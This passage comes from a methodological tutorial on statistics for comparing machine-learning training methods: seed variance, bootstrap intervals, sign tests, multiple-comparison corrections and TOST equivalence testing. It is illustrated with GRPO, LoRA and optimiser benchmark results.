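The t interval assumes roughly normal differences, and a few runs can't confirm that. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026), ordinary GRPO scored 7.7% on two training seeds and 43% to 47% on the other two, so its mean of 26.4% is far from all four scores. Reporting how often training collapses is more useful here, although two collapses in four runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

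An unusually good run can do odd things to the interval. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) lists every run of two GRPO variants, Sign and DrGRPO, on a set of school mathematics problems. They have five seeds in common:

| Seed | DrGRPO | Sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 82.18 | 93.63 | 11.45 |
| 43 | 81.88 | 84.08 | 2.20 |
| 44 | 80.89 | 84.61 | 3.72 |
| 45 | 81.73 | 82.64 | 0.91 |
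| 46 | 82.11 | 84.15 | 2.04 |

Sign won on all five seeds, by 4.1 points on average, but the paired interval runs from −1.2 to 9.3. Deleting seed 42, Sign's best result, would change the interval to 0.4 to 4.1 and make Sign look like a clear winner, because one extreme difference raises the standard deviation much more than the mean.

A sign test avoids the problem by counting only which method won each pair. If the methods were equally good, one of them would win all five pairs with probability $2/2^5=0.0625$, just above the usual 5% threshold. With three pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, as Shoeb and colleagues point out about their own results. A sign test therefore needs at least six pairs to reach 5%, however large the differences are.

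### Intervals that leave out retraining

Papers often train each method once and use the test items to calculate an interval for the difference between the methods' scores. They usually do this with the bootstrap, which draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this hundreds of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

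Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated how often intervals computed by resampling only test items contain the true difference between two methods. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a random item of one kind above a random item of another. They made the two methods equally good, so the true difference was zero, and scored all runs on a shared test set with 2,000 items of each kind. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. When scores varied across training seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, these intervals contained the true difference about 53% of the time instead of 95%.

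Averaging more runs didn't improve the interval's coverage, because the interval shrinks about as fast as the real error does. Coverage stayed near 53% with 2 runs per method and with 12. If the errors are roughly normal, this means the interval was about 2.7 times too narrow throughout.

Resampling the training runs as well as the items raised coverage to between 94% and 95% with five to eight runs per method. With two runs, coverage was still only about 84%, because two runs are too few for the bootstrap to estimate the variation between runs. The items-only interval is valid for comparing two finished models, which is enough for someone choosing which of them to use.

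Real experiments show the same gap. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining one fine-tuning recipe with only the seed changed. The size of the test set implies a sampling error of ±3.4 points, but the variation from training was roughly twice as large. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports that, in comparisons based on test items, Gemma-2-2B scored reliably below two other models on chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference text. Intervals based on training seeds could not confirm any difference on that measure.

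### Reasoning models on 30 questions

In early 2025, many teams reported that reinforcement learning had made small language models better at mathematics. A common test was AIME 2024, a school competition with 30 questions, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. A model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between runs. The paper reports this as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the standard deviation on 30 independently answered questions can't exceed 9.1, so the upper figure must be a range.

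They then re-evaluated published models in one standard set-up, with ten evaluation seeds on the small tests. Several of the models started from the same base model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8. The last column below gives the Welch interval calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Model after reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | Gain | 95% interval |
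|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 2.6 | −3.5 to 8.7 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 3.3 | −1.8 to 8.4 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 | 1.1 to 10.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 7.6 | 3.3 to 11.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 | 2.8 to 13.8 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues emphasise that the gains fall within the range of the base model's own scores, so a single evaluation could easily have produced such a gain by luck. But comparing the gains with that range is too strict a test of the ten-seed averages, for the same reason that checking whether standard-deviation bars overlap is too strict, and three of the five intervals exclude zero.

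Their overall conclusion, that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly on this base model, is better supported because it draws on six tests. On AIME 2025, the next year's competition, STILL-3's gain shrank to 1.7 points and FastCuRL's to 4.7, while DeepScaleR still gained 8.0. Reinforcement learning helped more on models without such training, raising Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH500, a larger mathematics test.

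An evaluation seed changes the answers a finished model gives, while a training seed changes the model itself. Twenty evaluation seeds can show that the published DeepScaleR model is better than its base model on these questions, but not that the DeepScaleR recipe would produce a better model again, because there is only one training run.

Later studies followed up both problems. When Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question in *Evaluation is All You Need*, repeating the whole evaluation changed scores by at most 1.4 points. But using different public versions of the AIME questions, which handle the figures differently, changed scores by up to 3.9 points, and averaging can't remove that difference. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) disputes the contrast between base models and models already trained to reason. Base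 models may score badly because they have seen few tasks of this kind, so part of their gain could come from familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning.

More papers now repeat the training too. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) reports training seeds and evaluation seeds separately. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares Cue-GRPO with GRPO on AIME questions, using three training seeds. Its main experiment used seed 42.

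| Gain of Cue-GRPO, in points | Seed 7 | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on one attempt | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.8 to 2.1 |
| Correct at least once in 256 attempts | 3.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 0.8 to 6.0 |

With the main seed alone, Cue-GRPO would have seemed better on both measures, but the repeats support only the second gain. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports a similar reversal for a model trained on its own majority answers, whose accuracy changed by 4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three seeds.

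Training variance is sometimes less of a problem. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), reinforcement learning on programming problems gave standard deviations between seeds of about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

### Many datasets

More seeds on one dataset don't help much to show that a method is better across datasets, because the dataset is then the unit of repetition. Demšar's 2006 paper on comparing classifiers recommended non-parametric tests, which use the signs or ranks of the differences instead of their raw sizes. These tests suit comparisons across datasets because a gain of 2 points can be large on one dataset and trivial on another. In a sign test, winning on 9 of 10 datasets is significant ($p=0.02$), but winning on 8 is not ($p=0.11$). Both p-values are calculated as if the datasets were a random sample of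 the problems people care about, which they rarely are.

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a stratified bootstrap for reinforcement-learning benchmarks with many tasks but only a few runs on each. It repeatedly resamples the runs separately within each task and recalculates the overall score, which gives a confidence interval for that score. Pooling the tasks makes good use of the few runs available. The interval accounts for random variation between training runs on those tasks, but not for the choice of tasks.

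### The best of several variants

Researchers often try several versions of their method and report the best. Suppose ten variants are all exactly as good as the baseline, and chance variation gives each score a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the best of the ten scores will be about 0.77 points too high. Running many significance tests creates the same problem. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold is $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$.

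The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) applied it to variants of DPO, using five seeds each on school mathematics problems. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than ordinary DPO ($p=0.013$), and DPOP scored 3.9 points higher ($p=0.019$). Both differences would be significant at the 5% level, but neither was at the corrected threshold of 0.0026. STILL-3's gain in the AIME table, with $p$ about 0.02, would also not be significant after correction for the nine models that started from the same base.

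ORPO's gain may still be real even though it fails the corrected test, because Bonferroni's correction is strict and five runs can easily miss a real gain. A better next step is to retrain the winner and the baseline with new seeds and analyse only the new runs, since they weren't used to pick the winner.

The DPO study also shows why it is worth checking that changing the seed affects training. Twelve of its 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss on all five seeds. The seed apparently made no difference to training for those variants, so their five runs provide no more evidence than one.

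### Runs that are too large to repeat

Repeating a large pretraining run can cost as much as the original. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) describes running multiple seeds for every optimiser and model size as computationally impractical. Critics can answer that a single pair of runs doesn't show whether a difference comes from the method or from chance. A possible compromise is to measure the variation between seeds on smaller models and assume that large ones vary no more.

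Several recent papers have measured how much results vary between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens had final losses with a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. If the two effects were independent, they would combine to about 0.0105. Either one alone therefore seems to produce most of the variation, so fixing the other does little to reduce it. But each figure comes from only five runs, and the true standard deviation in the first case could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.024.

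*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared repeated runs of a 124-million-parameter model along the whole training curve. The ratios it reports imply an average loss gap of about 0.011 to 0.016 between two runs, which is not the same as the spread of final losses. Some variation remains even with a fixed seed. When *Variance-Adaptive Muon* reran experiments with the same nominal seed, the losses differed by up to 0.0029.

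These figures give a rough threshold for a single pair of runs. If each final loss has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the runs are independent, their difference has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so a lead must exceed $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma\approx2.8\sigma$ to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is about 0.014 for $\sigma=0.005$, which Akhtar and colleagues saw between seeds in their small language models, and about 0.023 for $\sigma=0.0082$.

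In Wen and colleagues' study, Muon's lead on the largest model at the longest training length is 0.004, which is far below both thresholds and could easily be luck. But Muon finished ahead in all 16 combinations of model size and training length. If the two optimisers were equally good, the probability of one of them winning all 16 would be only 1 in 32,768. Single runs at many sizes can therefore provide much of the evidence that repeated runs at one size would provide about which method is ahead. The 0.04 lead of Muon with Hyperball at 8 billion parameters exceeds both thresholds on its own, so luck is unlikely to explain it.

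The weak point is the assumption that the noise carries over from small runs to large ones. Larger models varied less in the programming experiments, but those used reinforcement learning, and few people have measured seed variation in very large pretraining runs. The standard deviation of small runs also can't be used to estimate how often a large run collapses.

Work on pre-pretraining, in which a model trains on an artificial language of nested brackets before real text, shows why a few repeats are worth the compute. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), many set-ups with 154-million-parameter models did better in some of three runs and worse in others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used models with 3 billion parameters, and that part of the study alone took about 1.07 trillion tokens. Most of its results come from single runs,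 but the team trained the configuration most important to its conclusions with three seeds and compared the methods within each seed. The main effect kept its direction and size across the seeds. A smaller effect, on recalling text word for word, appeared with two seeds and reversed with the third.

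## What it takes to show that two methods perform equally well

A significance test that finds no difference between two methods doesn't show that they perform equally well, because the test can miss a difference that exists. Papers often make this mistake when they claim that a method that is simpler or needs less compute performs "on par" with the baseline. Suppose a new method is 2 points worse than the baseline, each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, and researchers train each method three times. An ordinary t test at the 5% level will miss the difference in about 54% of such experiments. With two runs per method, it will miss the difference in about 78%, so researchers who treat a non-significant result as proof of equal performance can get that result more easily by doing fewer runs.

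Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result. This misinterpretation is still one of the most widespread in the scientific literature, according to Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*.

An experiment can show that the difference between two methods is smaller than some equivalence margin $\delta$. It can't show that they are exactly equal, because however many runs it includes, it could miss a small enough difference.

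### Two one-sided tests

The standard way to show that two methods perform equally well comes from pharmacology, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. Researchers used to test for a difference and, if they found none, check that the test would probably have detected an important one. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) compared this practice with another procedure, now usually called TOST.

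The older practice, which passes a drug when the measured difference is not significant, can fail a drug because the study was more precise. If the margin is 1 point and a study measures a difference of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.3, the difference is not significant and the drug passes. If a larger study measures the same difference with a standard error of 0.1, the difference is significant and the drug fails, even though the evidence that the difference lies within the margin is much stronger.

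TOST starts from the opposite assumption, that the methods differ by at least the margin, and asks the data to refute it. Let $\bar d$ be the measured advantage of the new method and $SE$ its standard error, calculated as for the paired or unpaired intervals in the previous section. The procedure uses two t statistics:

$$t_{\text{low}}=\frac{\bar d+\delta}{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad t_{\text{high}}=\frac{\bar d-\delta}{SE}.$$

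A large positive $t_{\text{low}}$ is evidence that the new method is not worse by $\delta$ or more. A large negative $t_{\text{high}}$ is evidence that it is not better by $\delta$ or more. The methods count as equivalent at the 5% level if $t_{\text{low}} > t_{0.95}$ and $t_{\text{high}} < -t_{0.95}$, where $t_{0.95}$ is the 95th percentile of the t distribution. Rearranging the two conditions gives

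$$-\delta < \bar d - t_{0.95}\,SE \quad\text{and}\quad \bar d + t_{0.95}\,SE < \delta,$$

so the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the margin. It is a 90% interval, not a 95% one, because it leaves 5% outside each end. The true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, and running two tests requires no correction.

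The five pairs of runs in the previous section's invented example had a mean difference of 0.70 and a standard error of 0.141. With four degrees of freedom, $t_{0.95}$ is 2.132, so the 90% interval is 0.70 ± 0.30. The two methods count as equivalent with a margin of 1.5 points but not with a margin of 1 point, because the upper end of the interval is 1.0015 before rounding.

### Four verdicts

Researchers can run an ordinary test for a difference alongside TOST, and the two can disagree. The margin is 0.5 points in all of these invented results. The 95% interval shows whether the new method is superior, and the 90% interval shows whether the methods are equivalent.

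| Advantage | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.41 to 1.19 | 0.47 to 1.13 | superior |
| 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.34 | −0.20 to 0.30 | equivalent |
| 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.07 to 0.33 | superior and equivalent |
| 0.30 | −0.48 to 1.08 | −0.36 to 0.96 | undecided |

A paper that only tested for a difference would report "no significant difference" for both 0.05 and 0.30, but only 0.05 supports a claim of parity. The interval around 0.30 is so wide that the new method might be a full point better. The advantage of 0.80 is clearly above zero, but its interval extends below the margin of 0.5, so we can't quite conclude that the advantage exceeds the margin.

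If a method uses fewer resources, showing that it is not worse by more than the margin is often enough. Statisticians call this non-inferiority. It requires only the test with $t_{\text{low}}$, or equivalently a 90% interval whose lower end is above $-\delta$. The undecided result in the table passes, since −0.36 is above −0.5. Researchers should choose this one-sided claim before they see the data, because otherwise they can switch to it whenever the equivalence test fails.

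Over three seeds, Shoeb and colleagues' method for skipping training examples had almost the same average accuracy as its predecessor, and the lower end of the 90% interval for the difference was −0.74 points. These results show that the method loses less than 1 point of accuracy, but they don't rule out a loss of half a point.

### A Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that two methods are equivalent, rather than a yes-or-no verdict. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the true difference seemed before the experiment, and updates it with the data. The probability of equivalence is the share of the updated distribution that lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, an interval called the region of practical equivalence. A 2017 tutorial by Benavoli and colleagues on comparing classifiers uses this approach.

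For the five invented pairs, a prior that treats all values as equally plausible gives a 99.6% chance that the new method is better, an 11% chance that the difference is below 0.5 points, and a 95% chance that it is below 1 point. These probabilities are easier to use than a verdict of "not equivalent" at a margin of 1 point, which the data narrowly missed. But they depend on the prior, which can matter a lot with only five runs. Knopov and Shvai add that this Bayesian approach doesn't control the rate of false claims and has no formula for the number of runs. Lakens considers the two kinds of analysis complementary and suggests that researchers can report both.

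### The number of runs

Knopov and Shvai derive the number of runs that an equivalence claim needs. Suppose both methods have the same true average and the same standard deviation $s$ between runs, and researchers train each $n$ times without pairing. The standard error of the difference is $SE = s\sqrt{2/n}$. If $n$ is large enough to use the normal distribution, TOST succeeds when the measured difference falls within $\delta - z_1 SE$ of zero, where $z_1 = 1.645$ is the 95th percentile of that distribution. The probability of this, called the power, is

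$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{SE}-z_1\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For 80% power, the term in brackets has to be $z_2 = 1.282$, the 90th percentile, because the 20% of failures divide equally between differences that are too high and too low. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{2s^2(z_1+z_2)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

A study by Knopov compared two ways to train a joint energy-based model, an image classifier that can also flag unfamiliar images. One method used the standard procedure for generating sample images during training, and the other used a more complicated one. The score was the chance that the model rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, averaged over five test sets. The two runs with the standard procedure scored 0.6998 and 0.7047, and the two with the more complicated procedure scored 0.7003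 and 0.7155.

The averages differ by only 0.0056, and many papers would call that parity. But the 90% interval runs from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the range allowed by the margin of 0.01. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.0080, so the formula gives

$$n \ge \frac{2\times0.0080^2\times(1.645+1.282)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 10.96,$$

or 11 runs per method. With so few runs, the t distribution is more accurate than the normal one. Its percentiles are a little higher and depend on $n$, so the calculation has to be repeated until it settles, and it ends at 12.

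With two runs, the experiment had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence even if the methods were identical, because the runs would have had to give unusually similar results. More test images would hardly have helped, since most of the variation came from training.

| Margin | Runs per method, 80% power | Runs per method, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 45 | 56 |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 15 |
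| 0.015 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 5 |

Halving the margin from 0.01 to 0.005 roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the formula divides by the square of the margin. Knopov and Shvai found in simulations that the formula is unreliable below five runs, so they advise using five whenever it gives a smaller number.

These counts also assume that the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were the 0.0056 that Knopov measured, 12 runs per method would show equivalence only 36% of the time, and 80% power would take about 42 runs per method. The estimate of $s$ is also uncertain, because it comes from two runs of each method. Its 95% interval corresponds to needing anywhere from 4 to about 430 runs, so 12 is a rough guide.

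Showing equivalence does not take many more runs than showing superiority. By the normal formula, detecting a true difference of 0.01 with the usual two-sided test and 80% power would take about 10 runs per method, compared with 11 to show equivalence within 0.01. Parity seems easy to show only because many papers claim it without testing for it.

### Tests on 1,000 networks and 25 BERT models

Knopov and Shvai tested the formula on real training runs from two public collections. One has 1,000 small image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 with identical settings but different seeds. The other has 25 BERT language models, each pretrained from scratch and then fine-tuned on several tasks. These include RTE and MNLI, which test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, which tests whether it recognises the sentiment of a sentence.

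| Models and task | Test examples | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method, 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1.36 points | 33 |
| BERT, RTE | 277 | 6.09 points | 636 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 872 | 0.49 points | 5 |
| BERT, MNLI | 9,815 | 0.21 points | at least 5 |

Results from the same model and fine-tuning recipe vary almost 30 times as much on RTE as on MNLI. Showing that two methods are within a point of each other on RTE would take 636 repeats, which is too many to be practical, and even a margin of 5 points takes 27. A paper that tests both tasks with three seeds therefore has useful evidence of parity on MNLI but practically none on RTE.

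For SST-2, the measured standard deviation already includes everything that varies between runs on this test set. A common mistake is to add the error from having only 872 test sentences, which would raise the count from 5 to 20. Every model answers the same sentences, and 82% of them are answered correctly by all 25 models, so the models' scores differ less than they would on 25 separate tests. Without the added error, the result applies to these 872 sentences and not necessarily to others like them.

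Because the 1,000 networks share one recipe, two groups drawn from them at random have a true difference of zero, so the team could check the formula directly. For a margin of 1.73 points, the formula gives 12 runs per group, with a predicted success rate of 83%. TOST correctly found the groups equivalent in 79% of 5,000 draws. When the team shifted one group so that the true difference equalled the margin, TOST wrongly found them equivalent about 5% of the time, which is the intended error rate.

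They then compared pairs of recipes that shared seeds, subtracting the second score from the first.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference | 90% interval | 1-point margin | 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and SGD, CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | equivalent | equivalent |
| Two learning rates, MNLI | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | equivalent | equivalent |
| Two learning rates, SST-2 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | undecided | equivalent |
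| Two learning rates, RTE | 25 | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | different | different |
| 1 or 2 million pretraining steps, RTE | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | undecided | undecided |

On MNLI, one learning rate is reliably better than the other, but few people would care about a difference that small. On RTE, we can't tell from five pairs whether doubling the length of pretraining makes the model a little better or much worse.

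Adam and SGD (plain gradient descent or a close relative of it) were equivalent within 1 point after ten pairs of runs, one pair per seed. The team also checked every smaller set of pairs from the ten. Only 4% of the sets of two pairs would have shown equivalence, 3% of the sets of three, and 7% of the sets of five. A comparison with the usual two or three seeds would therefore almost always have failed to show that the two were equivalent.

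The two optimisers were shown to perform equally well only in a narrow setting. The networks are tiny and classify only about half of the images correctly, and both optimisers used the same learning rate of 0.001. If the learning rate had been tuned separately for each optimiser, one might well have outperformed the other.

### Small pilot studies

To use the formula, researchers need to know $s$ before the experiment. They can estimate it in a pilot study by training each method a few times, then calculate how many runs the real experiment needs. Knopov and Shvai tried this on the 1,000 networks with five pilot runs per method. They then drew fresh networks for the final test, because reusing the pilot runs would make the number of runs depend on the data under test.

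The experiments planned this way had a target power of 80% but succeeded only 66% of the time at a margin of 1.73 points and 60% at 1 point. About two thirds of the pilots underestimated the number of runs needed. An estimate of variance from a handful of runs is more often too low than too high. These networks also have a few very bad seeds, and ten pilot runs have a 60% chance of missing the worst 5% of seeds ($0.95^{10}\approx0.60$).

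A partial remedy is to plan with a pessimistic estimate of the variance, the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval. With five pilot runs per method, this multiplies the estimated variance by about 1.74. The success rates rose to 80% and 78%, but the average total number of runs, including the pilot, also rose, from 34 to 50 and from 77 to 121 respectively.

Pilot runs are even less help if training sometimes collapses. A method that fails in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of completing five runs without a failure. Equivalence tests can then pass far too often, because neither the mean nor the standard deviation reflects the failures.

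### How to justify a margin

A wide margin makes it easy to show that two methods are equivalent, so the choice of margin needs to be justified. Knopov and Shvai recommend using the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In their example, the new procedure is harder to implement and tune, and they judged that a gain below 0.01 wouldn't justify the extra work. They admit that Knopov chose this margin only when analysing the data, which is a weakness because a margin chosen after the results are known can be set to fit them.

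Two drug products count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average absorption lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Machine learning has no comparable standard, and a single margin wouldn't make sense for tests as different as RTE and MNLI. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking how large a difference would make a researcher pursue the subject further, or how large it must be for a theory to hold. They accept that people will answer differently, and want authors to justify their answer in the paper.

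When no such reason is available, Lakens allows researchers to set the margin at the smallest difference they could reliably detect with the number of runs they can do. This makes the experiment's limits explicit. But with few runs the margin can be wide, and a finding of equivalence is then little evidence that any difference is too small to matter. Knopov and Shvai decline to use this fallback.

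Authors sometimes call two methods equal because they differ by less than the variation between seeds, which in effect makes that variation the margin. This has some justification if the user will train only once. When the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point and the new method is 0.2 points better on average, a single run of it beats a single run of the baseline only about 56% of the time. But small losses can accumulate. A laboratory that replaces its method ten times, each time with one that may be up to 0.5 points worse, can end up 5 points below where it started even though every replacement passed the test. Comparing each new method with the original baseline, as well as with its predecessor, prevents this drift.

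For language-model pretraining, a margin in loss is hard to judge, but researchers can choose a margin in tokens and convert it to loss. On the curve fitted earlier to AdamW's losses on Wen and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter model, a difference of 0.01 in loss at 8× Chinchilla is worth about 28% more tokens, so a margin that looks tiny would allow a large difference in efficiency. A margin worth 5% more tokens is only 0.002. If large models varied between seeds as much as Akhtar and colleagues' small ones, with a standard deviation of 0.005, showing equivalence within 0.002 would take more than 100 runs of each method. That many runs would be too expensive, so researchers testing whether two optimisers are equally efficient at this scale will usually have to accept a wider margin or leave the question undecided.

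Authors should report the 90% interval alongside whatever margin they choose. A reader who prefers a stricter margin can then apply it without repeating the experiment.

### What the LoRA results establish

Lee and colleagues concluded that well-tuned variants of LoRA end within 1–2% of each other. That figure is the size of the gaps they observed, not a margin they set beforehand. They argue that the methods perform equally well because the best scores are close and the standard deviations overlap, rather than on the basis of an equivalence test. They trained each setting three times on Qwen and Gemma but not on Llama, where some of the larger gaps appeared, including 1.81 points between methods on mathematics with the 13-billion-parameter model.

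The published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate 90% Welch intervals for the two smaller models. The table shows each variant's accuracy on mathematics minus LoRA's, in percentage points, at rank 128 and with each method's best settings. MiLoRA starts from the weakest components of the original weights, and Init[AB] starts with random numbers in both of LoRA's matrices.

| Variant | Gemma-3-1B | 90% interval | Qwen3-0.6B | 90% interval |
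|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoRA | 0.50 | −0.73 to 1.73 | −0.15 | −0.54 to 0.24 |
| Init[AB] | 0.52 | −0.70 to 1.74 | −0.31 | −0.68 to 0.06 |
| MiLoRA | 0.17 | −1.11 to 1.45 | −0.43 | −1.01 to 0.15 |
| PiSSA | 0.22 | −1.14 to 1.58 | −0.17 | −0.49 to 0.15 |

On Gemma, all four variants are equivalent to LoRA within 2 points, but none is equivalent within 1 point. LoRA scores only 20.46% there, so 2 points is about a tenth of its score, and many people would consider a gain of that size worthwhile. On Qwen, where LoRA scores 49.60%, three of the four are equivalent within 1 point, and MiLoRA misses that margin by 0.01 points. Three runs were enough on Qwen because LoRA's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.18 points between runs, compared with 0.79 on Gemma. With Gemma's variation, showing equivalence within 1 point would take about 12 runs per method.

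The claim that all four variants are equivalent to LoRA needs no correction for multiple tests, since every test has to pass. But the intervals are probably a little too narrow, because each score is the best of 13 settings on Qwen or 36 on Gemma and comes from the same runs used to choose the best setting.

The title *Learning Rate Matters: Vanilla LoRA May Suffice for LLM Fine-tuning* makes a weaker claim than equivalence. Plain LoRA suffices if it is not much worse than its successors, so the claim depends on the upper ends of the intervals. On Qwen, none of the four variants is likely to be more than about a quarter of a point better than LoRA. On Gemma, the limit is about 1.7 points. The experiments are therefore good evidence against large gains from these four variants on these two models, and against even small gains on Qwen, but they do not rule out a gain of a point or more on Gemma.

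## Why two careful comparisons can rank methods differently

In September 2025, two teams published large benchmarks of optimisers for language models and disagreed about which are best. Wen and colleagues put matrix-based optimisers such as Muon and Soap ahead. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) put AdEMAMix and MARS ahead. Both are variants of AdamW that update each weight separately. AdEMAMix adds an extra, slow average of past gradients, and MARS adds a correction that reduces noise in the gradient.

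Both teams tuned their baselines and compared methods at more than one training length. Their disagreement therefore raises the question of whether a ranking of methods can be fair in general or only in a particular setting.

### The benchmark that AdEMAMix won

Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models with 11 optimisers, using roughly 30,000 GPU hours. Most were ordinary language models with 124 million to 720 million parameters. For each model and batch size, they tuned every optimiser near the Chinchilla length, then reused the settings for longer runs. They also retuned the smallest model for a run eight times as long.

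| Parameters | Tokens per batch | Leading optimisers in longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 16,000 | AdEMAMix, then AdamW |
| 124 million | 131,000 | AdEMAMix, then D-Muon, Soap and ADOPT |
| 124 million | 262,000 | AdEMAMix, then MARS |
| 720 million | 1 million | AdEMAMix, then MARS |

D-Muon is Muon with weight decay on all the weights. The original Muon has no weight decay on the hidden matrices and did much worse at every model size in this comparison. A paper that reports a result for "Muon" therefore has to say which version it used.

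The ranking hardly changed between 124 million and 210 million parameters. It was also similar for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, even though the team reused the optimiser settings from the ordinary model. The main exception was the longest mixture-of-experts run, where Soap beat AdEMAMix.

The two benchmarks contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. AdEMAMix came first in one, but Wen and colleagues didn't include it among their 11 optimisers, so their results don't conflict with that ranking. The direct conflict is over MARS, which finished ahead of Muon and Soap on the largest models in one study and behind them in the other.

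### Three possible causes

Wen and colleagues discuss the conflict in their paper and suggest three causes, based on what they call an initial investigation.

They think batch size is the main reason the rankings differ. Their own batches had at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with 16,000 and 131,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favour methods that average gradients or reduce their noise. The batch sizes probably differed because of hardware, since 128 of Google's TPU chips need large batches to be used fully and a few graphics processors don't.

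This explanation fits the evidence on MARS poorly. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did badly with 16,000 tokens per batch, rose to second place with 262,000, and was still second with 1 million. If MARS owed its high rank to small batches, it should have done best with the smallest ones.

The range of learning rates tested is a more convincing explanation. Wen and colleagues found that the best rates for 520-million-parameter models were mostly 0.004 to 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 on their larger models. In a sweep on the 124-million-parameter model, Soap and D-Muon did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried, so a higher rate might have been better. MARS scored about the same at every rate, so a low upper limit would have harmed its results less than those of the matrix-based methods.

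The third suggested cause is that Wen and colleagues tuned a separate learning rate for the embeddings in their Muon runs. Semenov and colleagues list a separate matrix learning rate among the settings they tuned for the original Muon, but not for D-Muon, the stronger version. This could have worsened D-Muon's results, but it wouldn't explain why Soap also finished behind MARS.

The studies also used different training text and different sequence lengths (512 tokens against 4,096), and either could affect the ranking. All three suggestions come from one side of the dispute, so independent tests would be especially useful.

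### Later tests

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) is the most direct test of whether batch size explains the different rankings, though it shares an author with the team that proposed that explanation. It compared Adam, Lion, Muon, Soap and Shampoo on 1.7 billion tokens, with each optimiser tuned separately at every batch size. Soap had the lowest loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012. At 2 million it fell to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. Muon and Shampoo also swapped places, but the gap was less than 0.004 either way, which could easily be chance.

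The team explains such reversals with a simplified loss, $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\theta_i^2$, where $h_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$. With a batch of $B$ examples, the measured gradient is $h_i\theta_i$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{c_i/B}$, where $c_i$ is the noise variance for a single example. Unlike plain gradient descent, Newton's method divides this gradient by $h_i$ before taking a step.

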